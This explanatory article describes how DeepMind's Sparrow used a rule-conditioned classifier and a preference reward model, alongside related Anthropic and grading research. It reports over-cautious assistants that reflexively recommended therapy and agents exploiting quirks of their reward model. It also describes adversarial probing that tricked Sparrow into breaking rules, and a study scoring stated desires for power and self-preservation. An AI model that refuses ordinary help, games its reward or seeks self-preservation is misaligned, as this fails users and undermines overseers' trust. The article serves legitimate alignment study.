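# How DeepMind's Sparrow combined rule-violation scores with a preference score

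## What Sparrow was and why it used two kinds of reward model

Sparrow was a research chatbot that answered questions and follow-up questions in conversation. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, announced it in September 2022. People judged which of several replies they liked best and whether Sparrow had broken one of 23 written rules. DeepMind trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgement, and the two models' scores together determined which reply Sparrow showed to a user and which behaviour was reinforced during training.

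Sparrow was built on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It could write a Google search query, take a passage of up to 500 characters from a result, and base its answer on that passage, which the user saw as evidence next to the reply. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) introduced Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* and call its task information-seeking dialogue. They chose this task over open-ended chit-chat because it is easier to judge whether the user got the information and whether a reply is harmful. They wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, a list adapted from the earlier "helpful, honest, and harmless". They replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

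DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the post that announced Sparrow, describes it as a "research model and proof of concept" and reports that people who tried could still trick it into breaking a rule 8% of the time. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who supervised the project, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had held it back because of "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later raised the possibility of a private beta in 2023, according to The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*. In March of that year, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) still described a wider release as planned. Bard, the chatbot that Google announced in February 2023, ran on a different model, LaMDA.

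### Learning from human feedback

Nobody can write a program that computes how good a conversation is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to approximate people's judgements. The reward model reads a reply and returns a score. It is trained on human ratings to give higher scores to the replies that raters preferred. A separate model, the agent, then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Because no person has to read these replies, the agent can be trained on far more of them than human raters could score.

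Training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Bai, Jones and colleagues measured this on a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then trained agents against one model and checked the results with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the agent was exploiting quirks of the model it was trained against. One remedy is to collect fresh human judgements of the improved agent, and DeepMind built its whole pipeline around doing so.

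### Two rating tasks, two kinds of reward model

DeepMind recruited its raters through an online crowdsourcing platform. All lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and held at least an undergraduate degree. They practised on five to ten worked examples before they saw real data.

In the response preference task, a rater read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several candidates for the next turn. The chosen turn then joined the dialogue, and the rater went on to the next choice. A model wrote the candidates for both the user's and the agent's turns. A typical comparison offered four agent replies, two written without a search and two that each relied on a search result, so a single choice carried information about the wording, the search query and whether evidence was worth showing. Before choosing, the rater also judged whether the agent should have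 searched, whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

Picking a favourite reply is a loose instruction, and raters often disagreed. In DeepMind's main evaluation, raters choosing among three replies agreed on the winner 67% of the time, excluding ties. Glaese and colleagues call this fairly low, but note that earlier projects had trained useful models on judgements just as noisy.

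In the other task, adversarial probing, participants tried to make Sparrow break a rule. The screen showed one rule, such as that Sparrow should not make assumptions about the user. The participant had to choose a topic where Sparrow might break the rule and try to steer it into doing so through a reasonable conversation. The same participant then rated whether Sparrow had followed the rule on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind discarded the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to break or follow. Because some rules concern threats or sexual aggression, participants could skip a rule without penalty, and DeepMind capped the amount of data it gathered on sensitive topics.

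DeepMind used the preference choices to train the Preference RM (RM for reward model), which predicts which of several replies a rater would choose. It used the verdicts on rules to train the Rule RM, a classifier that takes a dialogue and one rule and estimates whether Sparrow followed the rule. DeepMind also used both tasks to evaluate models. The preference rate, its measure of helpfulness, was how often raters chose a model's replies over those of competing models. The violation rate was how often probing got a model to break a rule.

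The cycle started from Chinchilla with no further training, only a hand-written prompt that showed a polite, well-informed assistant in conversation. Glaese and colleagues call this baseline Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla, or DPC. Raters talked to DPC and judged its replies. DeepMind used their ratings to train the first reward models, then used those models to train a better agent for raters to talk to and judge. It then added the new ratings to the training set and repeated the process.

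Anthropic has decent evidence that a cycle of this kind is worthwhile. Bai and colleagues updated their agent roughly once a week for about five weeks. To rule out more data as the only reason it improved, they trained two agents on datasets of equal size, one with only early comparisons and the other with an even mix of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the agent trained on the mix. Judging also got harder as the replies improved. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of comparisons from the earliest data and 67% from the latest.

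### Why not a single score

A few months before Sparrow, Anthropic had built a simpler system that used one reward model for everything. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced two sets of comparisons. In one set, they asked the assistant for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It then trained one preference model, with a single output, on both sets.

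Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, since a preference model that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on data for one did much worse than chance on data for the other. A model trained on both kinds of data still learned both aims, and the assistant trained with it was very helpful and much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone.

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's agents gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending a therapist whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Flatly refusing a harmful request is easy to learn and already scores well. The comparisons also held little guidance on what a good answer to such a request looks like, because crowdworkers in the provocation task had always picked the worse reply.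 Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. When a single score covers both aims, the balance between them depends on the mix of training data, so developers have to change the mix to adjust it.

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model of up to 137 billion parameters, had come closer to Sparrow's design. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) drew up a detailed list of safety objectives and asked crowdworkers to check replies against them. A reply scored 1 if at least two of three crowdworkers cleared it on every objective, and 0 otherwise. LaMDA learned to predict this label, dropped any candidate reply whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by quality. Unlike Anthropic's preference model, LaMDA kept safety separate from quality, but its single safety label did not record which rule a reply had broken.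 A reply with unwanted investment advice received the same 0 as a reply with a racial slur. LaMDA also relied on supervised training, filtering and ranking, with no reinforcement learning.

Glaese and colleagues wanted to keep the per-rule information and use it in training, partly because a preference vote misses certain faults. A rater may well like a friendly reply in which the agent falsely claims to have a body or to have taken some action in the real world, and the vote would not record that the claim was false. A written rule directs the rater's attention to the fault. The researchers also expected detailed rules to be useful later, since developers can change the rules' relative weights after collecting the data, which a single merged label does not allow.

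DeepMind's researchers tested the claim that specific rules produce better data. Participants held 1,078 conversations with DPC, trying to make it break one specific rule in about half of them and a general rule against harmful statements in the rest. Although the second group's instructions included the specific rules as examples, participants who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get DPC to break it. The gap was especially large for financial advice, which participants rarely thought to try unprompted. Other raters then reviewed all the dialogues. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 on whether any specific harm rule had been broken and 0.37 on the general rule.

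Neither figure is high, and even at 0.53 there is a good deal of disagreement in the labels. The experiment also covered only harm rules. It supports asking people narrow questions, but it doesn't show that a single reward model must fail, and Anthropic's assistant is fair evidence that one can work reasonably well.

### Where the 23 rules came from

The rules fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of rules | Example, in paraphrase |
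|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Make no harmful generalisations about groups of people |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Make no threats |
| Self-anthropomorphism | 4 | Do not pretend to be human or to have a life history |
| Misinformation | 7 | Give no financial advice, though general questions about investment are fine |
| Other | 5 | Do not repeat yourself needlessly |

"Self-anthropomorphism" means that the agent presents itself as a person. The "other" group contains four rules about ordinary helpfulness, such as staying on topic, and the general rule against harm, which Glaese and colleagues added for the experiment above.

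The researchers based the helpfulness rules on failures they saw in DPC. This approach did not work for the rules on harmful language, because DPC seldom produced any unless a user provoked it. The researchers instead wrote those rules from published taxonomies of online abuse and of the risks of language models, then looked for cases where the model broke them. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, and the conspiracy-theory rule drew on a Wikipedia article. Every rule had to be short and make sense alone, since a participant might see a different one in each conversation.

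DeepMind's researchers wrote the list to test the method and, by their own account, "did not aim for completeness". When participants probed the general harm rule, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained harms that no specific rule covered, all of them misinformation or information that is dangerous to share. Data scientist Eugenio Zuccarelli objected in an interview with VentureBeat that fixed rules will always miss rare and sensitive cases and will become outdated. Irving hoped for many more rules, arranged in a hierarchy with a few broad principles at the top and detail about particular cases below. He wanted outside experts and the public to help write them, not only DeepMind's researchers.

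## How one classifier scored 23 rules

DeepMind trained a single classifier, the Rule RM, to score all 23 rules instead of training one for each. The Rule RM takes the text of a rule as input along with the dialogue, so the same network can check whether Sparrow made a threat and whether it gave medical advice. Glaese and colleagues call it a conditional classifier because its output depends on which rule it is given.

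### A yes-or-no question

DeepMind built the Rule RM from Chinchilla, the language model that Sparrow is also based on. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so the researchers had to phrase the judging task as text to continue. They used a template with blanks for the dialogue and the rule. It opens with a sentence introducing a conversation between a user and an AI system called Sparrow, followed by the dialogue, with markers at its start and end. It ends with the question "Did Sparrow follow the rule", the rule in full, and a space for the answer.

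Training raised the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which was Yes if the rater had judged that Sparrow followed the rule and No if the rater had judged that Sparrow broke it. The penalty for each example was the negative logarithm of that probability, known as cross-entropy loss. If the model puts 90% on Yes, the penalty is about 0.1 if the rater agreed and about 2.3 if the rater disagreed, so training penalizes confident mistakes far more than less confident ones.

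This is a version of instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a language model on tasks described in ordinary language. Chinchilla had already been trained on a great deal of text about insults, lawyers and investments, and putting the rule in words lets the classifier use what it learned from that text. Glaese and colleagues chose the method because it worked well with small amounts of data. They also tried fine-tuning Chinchilla on other datasets described through instructions, but this did not make it significantly better at predicting violations.

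Raters judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule at any point in the conversation, and the Rule RM learned to predict that judgment, so a low score does not show which of Sparrow's replies broke the rule.

The order of the template reduces the computation needed to ask 23 questions about every dialogue. Chinchilla processes text from left to right, so its computation for the dialogue does not depend on anything that comes later. Because the rule comes near the end, the 23 prompts are identical up to the first word of the rule, and the system can process that shared part once and reuse the result. Suppose a dialogue takes up 1,000 tokens and each rule, with the end of the question, takes up 30. Processing every prompt from scratch would mean processing 23,690 tokens, while reusing the shared part reduces the total to 1,690. If the rule came before the dialogue, the system would have to process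 the dialogue again for every rule.

DeepMind also saved memory by fine-tuning only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and freezing the other 64. The Rule RM, the Preference RM and Sparrow's own language model could then share one copy of the frozen layers. At the two bytes per parameter DeepMind used in training, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters occupy about 140 gigabytes, so 23 full copies, one for each rule, would have needed more than three terabytes.

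The rule score is the probability that Sparrow followed the rule, so higher is better. A rule score of 0.9 for "no threats" means that the Rule RM estimates a 0.1 probability of a threat. The paper is inconsistent about whether the score measures following or breaking a rule. In the prose, Glaese and colleagues define the Rule RM's output as the probability that Sparrow broke a rule, but in the formula for choosing among replies, they use the probability that Sparrow followed it. The template's question is whether Sparrow followed the rule, so the probability of Yes fits the formula, and subtracting it from one gives the probability of a violation described in the prose.

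### The ratings it learned from

Most of the training material came from adversarial probing dialogues. DeepMind collected 14,576 of them and had each one rated for one or more rules. It also used ratings of ordinary conversations in which nobody was trying to cause trouble. The counts that the paper lists for each rule add up to about 27,500 ratings, and in roughly a quarter of them the rater found a violation. The researchers split the dialogues at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. (The appendix gives the length of training as one pass over the data in one place and six in another.)

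Reducing the five-point ratings to break or follow makes training simple, but it produces the same label whether a rater was fairly sure or certain that Sparrow had broken a rule. The labels also don't measure severity, so a mild insult and a vicious one both count as one broken rule. A low rule score therefore indicates a likely violation, which may be trivial.

DeepMind also dropped the "unsure" ratings, which removed the cases where people found the rule hard to apply. The Rule RM still has to score such cases when Sparrow talks to users, but it was trained on fewer of them than you would expect from the number of ratings.

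Training on all the rules together matters most for the rules with little data. The number of ratings per rule ranged from 284 for sexual aggression to 4,302 for claims to feelings or opinions. After the 70/30 split, a separate classifier for sexual aggression would have had about 200 training examples, of which perhaps 26 showed a violation. The shared model could apply to that rule what it had learned about insults and harassment. In principle, a developer could also put a new rule into the template without retraining, though the model might answer badly on a rule unlike the 23 it was trained on.

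### Specific rules against a general one

DeepMind's main evidence for asking narrow questions is the experiment with 1,078 conversations, in which people tried to make DPC break either a specific rule or the general harm rule. To make violations easier to find, the researchers varied DPC's prompt at random. Some participants talked to the usual polite assistant, while others talked to a version whose prompt left out the examples of the assistant declining to give opinions or medical advice.

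Other raters then judged every conversation against all the rules, including the general one. Two raters judged each rule independently, and no rater judged more than five rules per dialogue, to limit fatigue. DeepMind did not normally run this second round, but the comparison required it to determine how often people looking for harm in general had happened to get financial advice from DPC.

People who targeted one rule had more success at getting the model to break it, which matters mostly for data collection. A classifier cannot learn to recognise a violation that hardly ever appears in its training data, and specific instructions let researchers collect more examples of the rare violations.

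The second round also supplied the figures for agreement between raters. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement expected if the ratings had been shuffled at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The alpha of 0.53 for the specific harm rules means that raters disagreed 47% as often as chance would predict. The alpha for the general rule was 0.37, which means they disagreed 63% as often as chance would predict. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 for the specific rules and 0.29 to 0.46 for the general rule, do not quite overlap.

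Some of that gap may come from how the researchers merged each dialogue's verdicts on the specific rules into a single verdict on whether any had been broken. Since nobody judged more than five rules per dialogue, a merged verdict presumably combined several people's answers, while a verdict on the general rule came from one person. Even with a specific rule, raters agreed poorly about microaggressions, which are subtle by definition. Glaese and colleagues suggest that better instructions or training might help.

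### Did the classifier benefit?

Better data helps Sparrow only if it produces a better classifier, so the researchers trained two classifiers and compared them. Both used the 538 conversations in which participants had targeted a specific rule, again with 70% for training and 30% for testing. One was a Rule RM like those described above. The other was a general safety classifier, which never saw the text of a rule and learned only whether a dialogue had broken any rule. The researchers counted a rule as broken if either of two raters thought so.

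Both classifiers then predicted whether a test dialogue had broken any rule. The general classifier made this prediction directly. With the Rule RM, the researchers scored the dialogue on each rule separately and took the highest violation probability. If the scores were 0.05 for threats, 0.10 for insults and 0.70 for medical advice, the prediction for the whole dialogue would be 0.70.

DeepMind measured the classifier's accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher violation probability to a randomly chosen dialogue in which raters found a violation than to a randomly chosen one in which they found none. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

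| Training data | Rule RM | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of the training dialogues | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of them | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The Rule RM did better with half the dialogues than the general classifier did with all of them. Needing less data is useful because each extra example of harassment requires someone to provoke it and read it.

These numbers warrant caution because the test set held only about 160 dialogues and, more importantly, the two classifiers differed in more than their access to rules. The Rule RM answered in words, using Chinchilla's existing vocabulary, while the general classifier produced a single number from a newly added output layer. A general classifier that answered Yes or No to a question about harm might have closed part of the gap. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of specific rules from the benefit of instruction tuning.

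The Rule RM needed fewer dialogues than the general classifier, but not necessarily less human effort. It learned from a separate label for every rule, while the general classifier got one label per dialogue. If raters checked all 23 rules twice for each of the 1,078 dialogues, they made nearly 50,000 judgements. Using fewer dialogues with more labels each is a good trade for researchers who are short of harmful examples, but less clearly so for those who are short of raters.

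AUC also depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks dialogues, so a classifier that gave 0.51 to every violation and 0.49 to everything else would score a perfect 1. Sparrow uses its rule scores in arithmetic, where their size matters. It also averages them across rules, whereas the experiment used only the worst one. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the Rule RM can tell good dialogues from bad, but weaker evidence that its scores are suitable for Sparrow's formula.

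### Whether one broad principle is enough

In 2023, a year after Sparrow, researchers at Anthropic asked whether a model needs a list of rules at all (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*). They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model does part of the human rater's job. It reads two replies and a written principle and picks the reply that fits the principle better, producing comparisons for training a preference model. The researchers trained one preference model on principles about five specific traits in a model: risk-seeking, insistence on having its own identity, and stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication. They trained others on nine principles that all amounted to choosing what is best for humanity.

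One of the general models learned from the same questions and pairs of replies as the trait model, and only the principles behind the choices differed. The researchers tested the models on nine sets of questions, most with one harmless answer and one risky answer, and recorded how often each model scored the harmless answer higher. The trait model did best, as expected, but the general models came close on some traits.

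They struggled most with self-identity, where they preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less clearly linked to the good of humanity. People looking for harm in DPC had the same difficulty with financial advice. A model or a person can work out from a general principle that threats are bad, but won't reliably work out that a chatbot should not claim to have a childhood or recommend a particular investment. Rules of this kind need to be written down because plenty of reasonable people would see no harm in breaking them.

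The broad principle did very well on more familiar harms. The general models beat the trait model on 500 pairs of replies for which four crowdworkers had all agreed which reply was less harmful. The general model that had also trained on a wider range of questions beat a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues then used that general model's training data, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual, more explicit principles. The assistant became evasive when trained without the helpfulness comparisons.

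The researchers trained models from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and on the trait questions the good-for-humanity principles seemed to work only at the largest size. Chinchilla, at 70 billion, falls between their two largest models. Parameter counts are a poor way to compare the ability of different companies' models, but a general rule may have been a worse option for DeepMind in 2022 than it would be for a developer with a stronger model.

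None of this contradicts the Sparrow experiment. In Anthropic's study a language model made the comparisons, so a vague principle could not lower agreement among human raters. Its preference models also gave each reply a single score, without recording which principle the reply violated. The study weakens any general claim that safety training requires a long list of rules. Kundu and colleagues conclude that both approaches have value, since detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms.

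They also acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model will fill in a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, and may favour views that are common there in ways that are hard to detect before release. A written rule against financial advice leaves much less to fill in, though a model might still break it. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained by Constitutional AI follows any specific principle in its constitution. DeepMind made this kind of check on Sparrow by measuring how often it violated each rule.

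### What Anthropic did with Sparrow's rules

Anthropic also borrowed from DeepMind's list. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) set out the principles behind Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, and eleven of them appear under a heading that credits Sparrow's rules. Anthropic merged some of the original rules, so that one principle covers both stereotypes and microaggressions, for instance, and another covers both having a body and acting in the real world. None of the eleven covers staying on topic, making sense or avoiding repetition.

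Anthropic also changed the form of the rules. Sparrow's rule is an instruction not to offer financial advice, and a rater can say whether a reply obeyed it. Anthropic's version instructs the model to choose the response that "least gives the impression of offering financial advice". This version can only rank two replies, so one is still preferred even if both recommend a stock.

During training, the model drew one principle at a time and used it to pick between two replies. It used each principle many times, but no reply received a separate score for each principle, and the resulting comparisons trained a single preference model. Claude's training therefore kept the wording of DeepMind's rules but not DeepMind's method of scoring each rule separately.

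Anthropic also reported that a broad principle, asking for the most harmless and ethical response, worked remarkably well. Its researchers tended to find that the model generalised less well when they tried much longer and more specific principles. This was an informal remark without figures, and it didn't separate the effects of length and specificity. Sparrow's rules are specific but mostly very short, so they may not have this problem.

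In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a new document, *Claude's Constitution*, which distinguishes guiding a model through clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating good judgement. An article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* finds that the document consists mostly of broad standards, with few clear-cut rules. It treats this as a development of the 2023 constitution, which already leaned towards broad standards.

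### Separate criteria in current grading

Anthropic has moved towards broad standards for guiding models, while much recent research on grading model outputs has moved towards narrower questions. Developers now commonly use a large language model (LLM) as a judge, often giving it a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes a shift away from single overall scores, which don't include reasons and are little help in finding out what went wrong.

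*Autorubric* (2026) presents a grading system that looks much like the Rule RM. It sends each criterion to each judge in a separate call, so two judges and 23 criteria would mean 46 calls. One argument for separate calls is that they limit halo effects, where a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. For example, a fluent, friendly reply might get undeserved credit for accuracy. Separate scores also let developers measure the reliability of each criterion and find the ones on which judges disagree, much as DeepMind found that its raters disagreed about microaggressions. Developers can also train a model on the specific criteria it fails.

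Despite these sensible arguments, the measured benefit of asking one question at a time may be small. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges scoring one criterion per request with the same judges scoring the whole rubric at once. Accuracy clearly differed between the two methods in only four combinations of judge and test set. This suggests that a capable judge can often handle the whole list at once. It is not evidence against writing detailed rules, since both methods use specific criteria. DeepMind had good reason to separate the questions for human raters, who tire and forget, but that reason may be weaker for a machine.

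*Open Rubric System* (2026) raises a further objection. Systems that grade a reply against a checklist often combine the results into one weighted number. The judge must then rate each reply in absolute terms, and its standards may shift between prompts, so that 0.8 on one question does not mean the same as 0.8 on another. The paper proposes comparing two replies directly, with the criteria and weights stated before scoring and the verdicts combined outside the judging model, where developers can inspect them. The objection partly applies to Sparrow. Anyone can look at its separate score for each rule, but the agent's choice of reply and its training both depend on an average.

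### Beyond 23 rules

Irving hopes for many more rules, which would test this design. The shared prompt limits the extra computation, since each new rule adds only its own few words, but human rating is harder to scale. Glaese and colleagues expect narrower rules to be easier to apply, but they note that nobody can keep more than a handful in mind at once. If each person checks five rules and each rule gets two opinions, judging one dialogue against all 23 rules takes at least ten rating sessions, and judging it against 500 would take at least 200. DeepMind normally avoided this by having each dialogue rated for only one or a few rules, but with a longer list, the same number of ratings would leave fewer for each rule.

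More rules would also bring more conflicts between them. A plain list cannot express that one rule matters only when another applies, or that meeting either of two conditions is enough. Glaese and colleagues point to research on arranging rules in a tree, where logical connections join simple questions at the ends of the branches. Experts can write the tree, or software can infer it from a policy document. The Rule RM could in principle answer the simple questions, but Sparrow did not use such a tree.

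The researchers thought experiments with human raters should determine how finely to divide the rules. They said the classifier worked well for their 23 rules, but expected that scaling it to hundreds or thousands would require further work on its architecture.

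## How the preference model scored helpfulness

Sparrow's Preference RM gave each possible reply a single score. Both of Sparrow's formulas use this score as the measure of helpfulness, although raters never scored helpfulness on a scale.

Sparrow's Preference RM learned from people's choices. An early OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), also used choices, because people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. The researchers showed people four options at a time to get more information from each reading of the prompt.

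### From choices to scores

The method resembles the rating of chess players. An Elo rating predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings, and is a special case of a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For Sparrow, the replies are the players and the rater's choice is the result. If r is a reply's score, the predicted probability that a rater chooses it is:

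P(reply i is chosen) = exp(r_i) ÷ (sum of exp(r_j) over all the replies on offer)

The softmax function turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose one reply scores 1.0 and the only other reply scores 0. The first reply's probability is 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. With two other replies that both score 0, it drops to 58%, and with three, to 48%.

DeepMind trained the preference model with the same negative-logarithm penalty as the Rule RM. In the two-reply case, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the reply the model scored higher and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. Glaese and colleagues print this term without its minus sign, as do Ziegler and colleagues. This is evidently a slip, because minimising the term as printed would make the chosen reply less likely. In some rounds of data collection, raters could also declare a tie, and for ties DeepMind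 trained the model towards equal probabilities. The basic Bradley-Terry model cannot represent ties, a limitation noted in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A large lead means that raters reliably pick a reply, but that reply may be only slightly better. The lead that best fits raters' choices is 0.85 if 70% of them prefer one reply to another, and 2.94 if 95% do. A clumsy sentence that almost everyone dislikes could therefore lower a reply's score more than a serious error that half the raters miss. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a study of reward models for role-playing dialogue, makes the related argument that a reward model should capture how much better the chosen reply is, as well as which reply is better, because the gap in quality varies from case to case.

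### Distractors and a fixed zero

DeepMind made several additions to this basic loss. The researchers first added a distractor to every comparison, a reply drawn at random from elsewhere in the preference data, to penalise off-topic answers. The other candidates all respond to the same conversation, so a model trained only on them might learn much more about style than about relevance.

Suppose again that the chosen reply scores 1.0 and its rival scores 0. If the distractor also scores 1.0, the chosen reply's probability is only 42%. If the distractor scores −2, the probability is 71%. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering the irrelevant reply's score, which requires the model to use the conversation to identify that reply. Random distractors are easy to identify, such as a reply about volcanoes in a conversation about mortgages. A reply that answers a slightly different question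 about mortgages is harder to catch. DeepMind acknowledged that Sparrow still sometimes gave off-topic answers.

Another problem with the softmax is that only the gap between scores affects its prediction, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so scores of 11 and 10 give the higher-scoring reply the same 73% chance of being preferred as scores of 1 and 0. The model can therefore learn which of two replies is better without learning whether either is good.

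Raters could supply the missing information by marking all the replies as bad. DeepMind then calculated the loss as if the rater had chosen an extra "phantom" reply with a score of 0. Leaving the distractor aside, if the two real replies score 1.0 and 0, the phantom's probability is 21% and the loss is 1.55. If both score −2, the phantom's probability rises to 79% and the loss falls to 0.24. Training therefore pushes the scores of replies marked as bad below zero.

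A phantom reply's score of zero is useful only if the other replies' scores are centred on zero. If ordinary replies drifted down to −10, a score below zero would no longer distinguish a bad reply from a normal one. DeepMind therefore added a term that squares the sum of the scores in each comparison. Scores of 11 and 10 give 441, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give 0, although both pairs predict the same choice because they differ by 1. The term pulls scores towards an average of zero, so a phantom reply counts as an average one.

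The match is only approximate, because the sum covers every reply in the comparison, including the distractor. If the distractor scores −2, the two real replies must total +2 to bring the sum to zero, so a typical real reply probably scores a little above zero. Sparrow's formula for choosing among replies subtracts a measured average rather than assuming the average is zero.

Researchers still use this kind of term. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) adds the same squared sum to the loss of a reward model for mathematical reasoning, and reports that this helps separate good answers from bad ones. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) extends the idea behind the phantom with a reward model that treats rejecting every reply as one of the options and fixes that option's reward at 0. A positive score then means that the reply is acceptable for that prompt. Sparrow's phantom entered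 the loss only when a rater had rejected everything, so a positive score from the Preference RM is weaker evidence that a reply was good enough.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that answered single questions and quoted a web page in support. It could reply "I don't know" when its answer scored below a threshold. On one test set, declining fewer than a third of the questions raised the share of attempted answers that raters found both plausible and supported from 80% to 90%. The threshold helped even though GopherCite's reward model had neither a phantom option nor a centring term, so scores can be comparable enough across questions to be useful without them.

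### Whether the evidence supports the answer

DeepMind also trained the Preference RM on an extra task from GopherCite, which was to predict whether a reply with evidence was both plausible and supported by that evidence. GopherCite's raters were told to call an answer supported only if the quoted passage convinced them, without any further information, that the whole answer was true.

With this task included, the full loss was:

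loss = α × (evidence loss) + (1 − α) × (choice loss) + β × (sum of scores)²

Here α sets the balance between the two prediction tasks, and β sets the strength of the centring. GopherCite averaged its two losses. Glaese and colleagues found that the evidence task and the "all bad" labels both improved the model's predictions of raters' preferences.

The evidence prediction came from its own output layer and did not enter the preference score directly. Training the model to recognise good evidence affected the score by changing the shared layers that fed both outputs. A poorly supported reply could still score well if raters tended to like such replies.

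*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives support from evidence a more direct role than Sparrow did, where raters could weigh their verdicts on the evidence as they liked. When the source documents can answer a legal question, the paper's procedure compares two responses first on whether they attempt an answer, then on whether the documents support it, then on correctness and completeness. The first difference decides which response is preferred, so if both attempt the question, a supported answer beats an unsupported one even if the unsupported one is more complete.

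An answer can also be supported by its source without being true. Menick and colleagues tested a version of GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited a page that quoted the company's slogan. A model that has learned to predict support would probably give that answer a high score.

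### The comparisons and the people who made them

DeepMind trained the Preference RM on about 73,000 comparisons:

| Replies in each comparison | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Two, without evidence | 6,094 |
| Two, evidence optional | 5,083 |
| Three, evidence optional | 6,034 |
| Four, evidence optional | 32,405 |
| Five, evidence optional | 245 |
| Two from GopherCite, both with evidence | 23,412 |

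The researchers split each comparison into pairs, matching the chosen reply with each of the others, and added a distractor to every pair. A four-reply comparison therefore produced three training examples. Counted this way, the four-reply comparisons supplied about two thirds of the examples, and those from GopherCite supplied about a sixth.

Only the mixed comparisons could train the Preference RM to recognize when evidence was worth showing, because both answers in GopherCite's comparisons always included it. Where a reply involved a search, DeepMind also trained the model on unfinished versions that stopped after the search query or the search result, so it could estimate whether a search was promising before Sparrow had written an answer. The training seems to have worked well. The final agent, which used both reward models to choose its replies, agreed with raters more than 90% of the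 time on whether a turn needed evidence.

Raters agreed much less about which of three replies was best, with 67% agreement and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. That alpha is between those for the specific harm rules and the general one, though the tasks and dialogues were different. DeepMind had already excluded the preference ratings of anyone who passed fewer than 75% of its comprehension checks.

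Carelessness is probably not the main reason raters disagreed. Ziegler and colleagues, who had written the instructions themselves, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on two tasks with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. Some replies are close in quality, and people weigh the same faults differently. DeepMind's 67% also comes from an evaluation that compared one model with two versions of the DPC baseline. Raters may well have disagreed more about replies from more closely matched models.

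The softmax can partly account for this disagreement, since the model learns a small difference in score when the vote is divided. But it learns the same small difference whether the replies were equally good or half the raters missed something. *Act-Adaptive Margin* describes Bradley-Terry training as sensitive to noise in the data and limited in how well it generalises.

### Two preference models in training, one in reranking

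DeepMind trained two versions of the Preference RM, one on all the comparisons, with and without evidence, and the other only on replies without evidence. Glaese and colleagues found that using both improved performance, but they regarded this as temporary and hoped that more data would allow a single model.

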